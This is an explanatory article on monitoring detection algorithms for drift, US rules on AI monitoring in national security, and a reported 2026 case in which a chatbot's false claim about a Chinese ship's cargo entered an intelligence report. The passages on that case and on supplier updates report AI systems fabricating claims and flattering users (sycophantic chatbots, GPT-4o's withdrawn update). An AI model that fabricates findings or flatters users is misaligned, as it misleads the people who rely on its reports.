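A drift detector may raise five alarms in the week after the first snow. Many evaluations would count the last four as false, and others would ignore them. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) proposes a fixed rule. Testers set a window of limited length after each known change. The first alarm in the window counts as a true detection, later ones in it count as repeated alarms, and any alarm outside a window counts as false.

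They calculate three quantities. The detection rate is the share of changes with a true detection. The false alarm rate is the share of false alarms among all alarms except repeated ones. (This is one minus the detector's precision, so it differs from the false positive rate used for algorithms.) The third is the average delay divided by the length of the window. A combined score multiplies them:

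score = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate) × (1 − relative delay)

Suppose a detector raises 12 alarms during a period with four real changes. Three alarms are true detections, five are repeats and four are false. The false alarm rate is 4 in 7, or 57%, if the repeats are left out, and 75% if they are counted as false. If the average delay is a quarter of the window, the combined score is 0.75 (the share of changes detected) × 0.43 (the share of non-repeated alarms that are true) × 0.75 (one minus the delay), or about 0.24.

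Iovine and colleagues tested ten error-rate detectors on 16 data streams. None was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while DDM raised few false alarms but was slow. All ten generally did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones.

A detector's performance also depended on the model it monitored. On one stream with gradual drift, DDM went about 238,000 items between false alarms when it monitored a simple probability model, but only about 1,400 when it monitored a decision tree. By an older combined measure, DDM was the best of three detectors with the probability model and the worst with the decision tree. An agency should therefore test a detector on the model the agency uses before relying on a published false alarm rate.

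The counting rule needs the date of each change. Researchers know it because they made the change themselves, but an intelligence service isn't told when an opponent buys new camouflage nets. Iovine and colleagues suggest human validation for such cases, which means someone has to investigate the alarms.

They also hold that a detector should respond only when errors increase, since improvements require no action. This is risky for a service that can measure only precision. When the developers of EMBERS removed social media from its sources, precision rose while recall fell, so a monitor that responds only to drops in precision would have raised no alarm as the system missed more protests.

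### Looking for what the algorithm did not flag

After the camouflage changed, only about one in 18,000 unflagged items was a missed launcher, so a random sample of 54,000 of these items would contain about three of the 55 missed launchers.

Even finding one launcher would be weak evidence of drift. The algorithm missed ten launchers when it worked as tested, and at that rate a sample of 54,000 items would have a 42% chance of containing at least one missed launcher. To estimate the number of misses to within about 25%, reviewers would need to find around 16, which would mean checking roughly 290,000 items.

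Stratified sampling divides the unflagged items into groups and samples the promising groups more heavily. Suppose that 33 of the 55 launchers are among the 10,000 items that scored just below the threshold. Reviewers who check a random 1,000 of these will find about three. Since they checked a tenth of the group, finding three means that it probably contains about 30 missed launchers. With 45 true detections, recall is then at most about 60%, because other launchers may have scored even lower. But if the camouflage works so well that only three launchers score high enough to be in the group, the reviewers will most likely find none. The agency can also group items by place and, for example, sample more images of the roads around known garrisons.

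Pham and colleagues developed a related method, CDSeer, for the telecommunications company Ericsson. Software groups recent items by similarity, and experts label a few from each group, totaling at most 1% of the data. A second model, the inspector, learns from these labels. A detector such as DDM raises an alert when the inspector's predictions begin to differ more often from the deployed model's. On Ericsson's data, CDSeer was 57.1% more precise than an earlier method while using 99% fewer labels. Its requests for labels are also predictable, so experts can plan the work.

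An intelligence service would find this harder to use. One per cent of a million items is 10,000, about nine times the analysts' normal queue. CDSeer's groups are also each meant to hold around 1% of the data, so 55 launchers would end up in groups of mostly harmless objects. The inspector would probably learn to miss them too. The method suits router faults and failed computing jobs better, because these are much more common than missile launchers.

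Planted test cases avoid most of the labour. Software can add 20 known launchers to the day's images, record which ones the algorithm flags and remove them before analysts see the queue. The algorithm should flag about 18 at the tested recall and about nine if recall has halved. If the agency raises an alert at 12 or fewer, the chance of a false alert is about 0.04% a day, and it would miss the halved recall on about 6% of days. These figures hold only if the planted launchers have the same camouflage as the real ones.

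A second sensor can supply real targets to test the algorithm against, so nobody has to make them up. Suppose a radar satellite finds 40 launchers in an area where the image algorithm flagged 18 of them. The algorithm's estimated recall is 18 / 40, or 45%, give or take about 15 points. This estimate is reliable only if the launchers visible to radar are no easier for the image algorithm to find than the others. If some launchers are in tunnels, both sensors miss them and the estimate is too high.

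| Method | Items for people to check | Expected result if recall has halved | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 54,000 | about 3 missed launchers | little, but the cost is prohibitive |
| Sample just below the threshold | 1,000 | about 3 missed launchers | launchers with low scores |
| Planted launchers | none | 9 of 20 flagged instead of 18 | camouflage unknown to the testers |
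| Second sensor | 40 radar detections | 18 of 40 flagged instead of 36 | launchers hidden from both sensors |

Planted launchers take little enough effort to use every day, and a second sensor is the better way to check whether they still resemble real launchers. The sample below the threshold is most useful after one of these two methods has given reason for doubt, because it can supply examples of what the algorithm now misses.

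### Retraining, a new threshold or withdrawal

Engineers cannot tell from an alert alone what to do. One practitioner whom Yang and colleagues interviewed had investigated a model that was getting worse and found that somebody had moved the camera. In a factory, an inspection program began rejecting good motherboards because a new batch had a different height. Turning the camera back fixes the first problem without changing the model, but the inspection program has to learn the new height.

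Pinto and colleagues give similar examples from fraud detection. A popular sale can cause false alarms, and a less strict model may be enough to fix them, while a new kind of fraud calls for a stricter model. If a data field suddenly arrives empty, the software needs to be repaired.

Changing the threshold takes minutes and needs no new training data. It works when the algorithm still ranks items correctly. If a new camera lowers every score by the same amount, a lower threshold restores both recall and the false positive rate. It helps much less with launchers under new nets, which may now score no higher than thousands of sheds and lorries.

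Retraining can teach the algorithm what the new launchers look like, but only if developers have examples. One practitioner told Yang and colleagues that retraining a whole model often took hundreds of hours on graphics processors, and another wanted to reuse old models when the same season returned. Yang and colleagues therefore combine several models. They give less weight to models that make mistakes and add a new one when the combined prediction is wrong, so a winter model can be given more weight again the following winter.

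The labels from the analysts' queue are a poor basis for retraining. Suppose analysts check the 1,045 items flagged after the change of camouflage, reject 20% of the 45 real launchers and accept 1% of the 1,000 false alarms. They will label 46 items as launchers, ten of them wrongly, and will label nine real launchers as harmless. If developers concentrate on the old model's false alarms when retraining, as they often do, the new model will learn from these nine to reject launchers.

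The 55 unflagged launchers do little damage as wrong labels. If developers take a random 10,000 unflagged items as harmless examples, they will include about half a launcher on average. The absence of those 55 from the launcher examples does more damage. The new model learns from the 36 launchers that the old model could still recognise, so it learns little about the camouflage that caused the problem.

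A second analyst who does not know the first one's verdicts could quickly recheck the 46 accepted items and the highest-scoring rejected ones. Developers need another source for the missing examples, such as the radar detections or a sample of items below the threshold. They should also keep some confirmed launchers out of training and run the old and new models side by side before switching. Otherwise a model that has learned the analysts' mistakes will look excellent when tested against the same analysts' labels.

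Withdrawing the algorithm is seldom the best way to find more targets. Analysts who look at a random 1,045 of a day's million images will find a launcher about one day in ten, whereas the degraded algorithm still leads them to 45 launchers a day. The case for withdrawal is stronger where people act on flags without an independent check, or where officers treat the absence of flags as evidence that an area is safe. An agency could stop those uses at once and keep using the algorithm for leads while engineers look for the cause of the degradation.

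### Who must monitor in the United States

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which carried out part of a presidential memorandum, NSM-25. The framework required monitoring mechanisms for "high-impact" uses of AI, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

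The framework almost certainly no longer applies. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the framework, but the framework was written to fulfil NSM-25, so it clearly counts as associated guidance. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* also reports that the framework is gone. The intelligence community's website still lists it on an undated page, *AI Ethics*, probably because nobody has updated the page.

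NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It does not specify how often systems must be checked or how much error requires an agency to act. It also defines "AI incident response" to include unintentional loss of performance, but the public text never uses the term again. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, objects that agencies get little guidance on how to protect people's rights.

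Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help with monitoring, because an agency that knows when a supplier changed the model can check whether its drift alerts began on the same day. But the memorandum also calls for using the newest models "without delay", and each replacement makes the old reference period less useful.

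The memorandum gave officials until 3 September to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Standard methods for testing AI were due for internal review by 3 October. It is unclear whether officials met these deadlines.

The intelligence agencies have a firmer obligation in law. Section 3334m of title 50 of the US Code, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, calls for policies that set conditions for continuously monitoring AI and for retraining or retiring models based on their performance. The Director of National Intelligence had one year from 22 December 2023 to complete the policies and must review them at least annually, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*. A presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute, so the duty remained after the framework ended. The law leaves the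 conditions to the policies, including how far recall may fall before an agency must retrain a model.

John Beieler, then the intelligence community's AI chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that a directive in preparation would cover the ongoing monitoring of deployed models. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence completed the directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of president, and later amended it to reflect Trump's executive orders. Under the directive, each agency's chief AI officer oversees its AI work, and a council of these officers handles risk management and shares best practices. NSPM-11 requires agencies to align their existing policies with it, so the directive may change again.

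New Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The rules cover programs written with AI's help and do not require drift monitoring. A similar record for detection algorithms would let engineers see whether performance began to fall when someone replaced the model or when conditions in the field changed.

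## Intelligence reports written with language models

When a detector flags an image or a phone, an analyst writes the report. Language models can now write it too, so a false alarm can reach a commander as finished prose. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot and was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026).

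### A question about a ship's cargo

The case began with information from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

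The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Officers treated it like any other report and began planning to intercept the ship. According to Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, four sources told CNN about the operation, two saying that armed personnel were getting ready to board and two that military aircraft were already in the air.

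Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely. They learned that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

Retellings of CNN's story differ on what this last check involved. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* reports that officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies, while most versions mention only a closer look at the report. If officials routinely compare such reports with the original data before an operation, a safeguard worked, though very late, but luck played a larger part if somebody happened to hear that a chatbot was involved and became suspicious.

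One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The claim about war is that person's judgement, since US forces never boarded the ship and nobody knows how China would have responded. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the government's own tools are mostly copies of commercial ones with cosmetic changes.

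### What officials have said since

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) shows that the whole account rests on four anonymous sources. Newspapers in many countries repeated it, but they relied on CNN, so they do not independently confirm it.

The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer CNN's questions. A Defense Department official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations and that it was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs" (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). CNN does not appear to have corrected the story.

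By 20 September, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had asked for investigations by the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. According to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), they wanted the inspectors general to have unrestricted access to this case, the Minab school strike and any similar undisclosed failures. Their letter also relied on press reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure.

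In late October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the ship in a letter about President Trump's own use of chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They asked for a briefing by 11 November. China's state-run Global Times published academics' calls for cooperation on AI safety in Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, but the Chinese government does not seem to have commented publicly.

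### A false alarm without a score

The chatbot gave the analyst a statement in ordinary English, without a score that an agency could compare with a threshold. A language model builds such a statement piece by piece, calculating how likely each possible next word is. These probabilities do not measure the chance that the ship is carrying nuclear parts. When a model produces a fluent but false statement, engineers call it a hallucination.

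An analyst can ask the model to rate its confidence, but the rating is also generated text, and it is useful only if somebody has checked how often answers rated "90% sure" are right. The analyst can also ask the same question ten times. If a detail such as a ship's cargo changes between answers, the model probably made it up. Matching answers can still be wrong, because the model may misread an abbreviation the same way every time.

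Developers can still train something like a threshold into a model by teaching it to decline questions. In September 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published results for two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave slightly fewer right answers, but nearly half of its answers were right, compared with about a quarter of the older model's. A ranking by right answers alone would put the older one first. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing in this way, because a wrong answer costs a model no more than "I don't know". (The questions were deliberately hard, so these error rates do not apply to reading a manifest.)

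A low base rate can also make most of the nuclear links that chatbots report false. Suppose only one of 10,000 ships carries nuclear components. If chatbots invent a nuclear link for one harmless ship in 1,000, the 10,000 manifests will produce about ten false reports and at most one correct one. An officer who receives only one of these reports doesn't see a queue of obvious mistakes that would suggest caution.

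Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) compares putting a chatbot's answer into a standard intelligence report to laundering, because readers who would be wary of the chatbot's answer assume that an analyst has assessed the evidence in the report. There was a "human in the loop" throughout, since people asked the question, sent the report and planned the boarding.

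Misses are even harder to see. If a chatbot summarises 500 manifests and leaves out the one suspicious item, the summary still reads smoothly. An analyst could find the omission only by reading the manifests, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Where the manifest could have stopped the report

There were at least five points at which somebody could have compared the claim with its source.

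| Step | Possible check | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers | Find the cargo in the manifest data | The analyst |
| AI drafts the report | Require a source for every claim | The analyst, or software |
| The analyst sends it out | Compare the report with the manifest data | A second analyst |
| Officers plan the boarding | Ask the Pacific command what its information says | The planning staff |
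| Forces get ready | Trace the central claim to its source | Senior officials |

The first check would probably have taken minutes, because the analyst was already working with information about the manifest. By the last check, aircraft were in the air. The second use of AI offered little chance to catch the mistake, because putting findings into a standard format does not involve testing them.

Adding reviewers helps only if they look at the evidence. If each reviewer who opens the manifest independently catches 80% of errors about the cargo, two reviewers will let 4% through. Ten reviewers who read only the finished report may let nearly all through, because a false cargo can be described as clearly as a real one. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding party.

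A comparison with the manifest would have shown whether the chatbot had invented an item or confused two ships. But if the manifest listed a real item with both civilian and nuclear uses, such as a vacuum pump, the item would have matched, and only a specialist could have judged whether the nuclear link made sense. It is unclear from CNN's account which kind of mistake this was.

Smugglers falsify manifests, so a ship carrying nuclear parts might list them as farm machinery. A reviewer who checked only whether a warning matched the manifest would then reject a correct warning. It is safer to identify the record that supports the nuclear link, whether that is the manifest, an intercepted message or a web page, and have someone read it.

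US intelligence agencies already have rules of this kind. They adopted common standards for analysis after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* says the methods behind these standards encourage analysts to "show their work". The standards, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and separate evidence from judgement, among other things. It is unclear whether the ship report fell under the directive or whether its author followed it.

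Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce. One source said the hallucination was not an isolated case in the intelligence community. Experienced officials complained that AI had increased the pressure to produce reports quickly, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*.

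Some experimental evidence supports the worry about trust, but none supports the claim about age. Defense One (2026) cites a January study from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results. It also cites a February paper from Princeton on "sycophantic" chatbots, which tend to agree with the user and so create false confidence. An analyst who asks "could this be for a nuclear programme?" may get a different answer from one who asks "what is this cargo?". Nobody has published the wording of the question about the ship.

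### How a language model goes out of date

Three parts of such a system can drift. The first is the model's stored knowledge, which ends at a training date. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from four popular chatbots. Some answers still named Francis as pope weeks after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. This is real drift, because the right answer to the same question had changed. An analyst might get a similarly outdated answer about a ship that has changed owner or a company that has come under sanctions since training ended.

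Developers try to fix this by letting the model search for current documents, but those documents change as well. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |

NewsGuard attributes the increase largely to web searches that return unreliable sites, including some that propagandists have filled with material for chatbots to find. Part of the increase comes from chatbots answering more often. In 2024 they repeated the false claim in 18 of every 69 answers they gave, or 26%, so answering every question at that rate would have raised the figure from 18% to 26% of all questions. The other nine percentage points of the increase suggest that the answers got worse, unless the questions that chatbots used to decline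 were harder than the rest.

A classified database can develop the same problem without any propagandist. If the false report about the ship stayed in the files that government chatbots search, the next analyst to ask about the ship or its owner could receive an answer that cites it as an official intelligence report. The chatbot's own mistake would then look like independent confirmation. Withdrawing a false report therefore has to include removing it, and anything based on it, from every collection that a model can search.

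The third source of drift is the supplier, who can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 by asking whether numbers were prime. In their first test, which contained only primes, accuracy fell from 98% to 2% because the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The model's behaviour had changed, but the size of the drop depended on the share of primes in the test. When half the numbers were prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as always giving one answer.

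Supplier updates have also gone wrong more recently. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. The company said its usual tests had looked good, but it had not been testing specifically for flattery. xAI told members of Congress that an "unintended update" had caused antisemitic output from its chatbot Grok in 2025, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon’s use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism* (2026). Users noticed both faults because the text was so odd, but they would have had much more trouble noticing that a model had started to misread one cargo code in fifty.

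A fixed set of test questions can reveal some of these changes. Suppose an agency has a chatbot read the same 200 old manifests every night and checks its answers against the confirmed contents. If the chatbot normally misreads 2% of the manifests, it will make about four mistakes a night. If an update raises the rate to 6%, it will make about 12. An alert set at nine or more mistakes would give a false alarm on about 2% of nights before the update and miss the change on about 15% of nights after it. But old manifests can't reveal that the chatbot doesn't know about a new smuggling route, and the test becomes worthless if the manifests end up in the training data.

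No evidence connects the ship incident with any kind of drift. A model that performed exactly as it had in its developers' tests could have made the same mistake. Outsiders cannot ask the model the same question because the public doesn't know which model it was.

### From drafting aid to machine-made product

US agencies used simpler language software well before chatbots. The CIA had programs that translated text and alerted analysts outside working hours to possibly important events, according to Fortune (2024). In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it was offering GPT-4 for top-secret networks.

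Use has grown greatly since then. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. The department later said that more than 1.3 million people had used it within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. If the total was 30 million, the average user asked about one question a week, so most people still used it only occasionally. But if just one answer in 10,000 put a false claim into an official document, there would be 3,000 false claims.

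In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to give its three million personnel access to leading AI models "at all classification levels". But Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

The department has also changed suppliers abruptly. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI on the battlefield*, it cancelled its contract with Anthropic after the company refused to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and turned to OpenAI. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists later arrangements with the makers of Grok and with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. Replacing one company's model with another's is a much larger change than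 an update. Error rates measured on the old model are a poor guide to the new one's, and instructions that staff refined for the old model may no longer work well.

In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said the agency was already circulating some products that "no human hands" had worked on. The NGA, which analyses satellite images and maps, planned to send commanders fully machine-generated intelligence by June 2026. It is unclear whether it met that date.

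The plan is understandable given the volume of data. The Cipher Brief reports that in 2023 NGA was taking in 70,000 new data points per second, or about six billion a day. A fixed template is also safer than a chatbot's free text if it contains only facts that software can trace to an image, such as the number of aircraft at an airfield. But without an analyst, nobody removes false detections before they reach the commander. In the Missouri missile search, the best combination that kept every real site would have sent out 16 real sites and 39 false ones. With a clear label, readers would at least know that no analyst had checked the product. The officers planning the boarding apparently did not know this until the last moment.

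### Models that sort and check

Language models may be more useful for deciding what analysts should read than for writing the conclusions. The best tests of this come from medicine. Researchers who review the evidence on a treatment search thousands of article summaries for the few that are relevant, much as intelligence analysts search reports. In 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues published tests in which a version of GPT-4 sorted summaries from ten such reviews. With carefully written instructions, it found about 98% of the relevant summaries and wrongly selected about 15% of the irrelevant ones.

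In the earlier example of 10,000 reports, 100 of them useful, these rates would produce a queue of about 1,580 reports, 98 of them useful. That is excellent for analysts who can read the whole queue. Analysts with time for only 500 would find about 31 useful reports, half as many as with System B, which raised far fewer false alarms. They would need the model to rank the reports as well.

Medical articles are an easier case than intelligence because researchers write them to be understood, and the reviewers had written down exactly what counted as relevant. An intercepted conversation may be in code, and the most important report may concern something nobody had thought to ask about.

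A model can also check a draft against its sources by looking for a passage that supports each statement. Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett found in 2024 that GPT-4 judged about 75% of statements correctly, averaging its results for supported and unsupported statements. Newer models may do better. Suppose a day's drafts contain 1,000 statements, 20 of them unsupported, and the model judges 75% of each kind correctly. It will catch 15 of the 20 and wrongly flag 245 supported ones. At two minutes each, an analyst could review the 260 flagged statements in just under nine hours, instead of spending 33 hours on all 1,000, but five unsupported statements would remain.

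That trade-off may be worthwhile for routine summaries, but it is a bad one for a report that could send soldiers aboard a Chinese ship, because such reports are rare enough for a person to check every important claim. Any automated check should also use a different system from the one that wrote the draft, since the same system may misread the ship's manifest in the same way.

Analysts still have to do this work when a report includes links and citations. In the European broadcasters' study, 31% of the chatbots' answers had serious problems with sources, including missing, misleading or wrong citations. Ordinary software could have confirmed that a quoted line appeared in the Chinese ship's manifest, but an analyst would have had to decide whether the line described part of a nuclear weapon.
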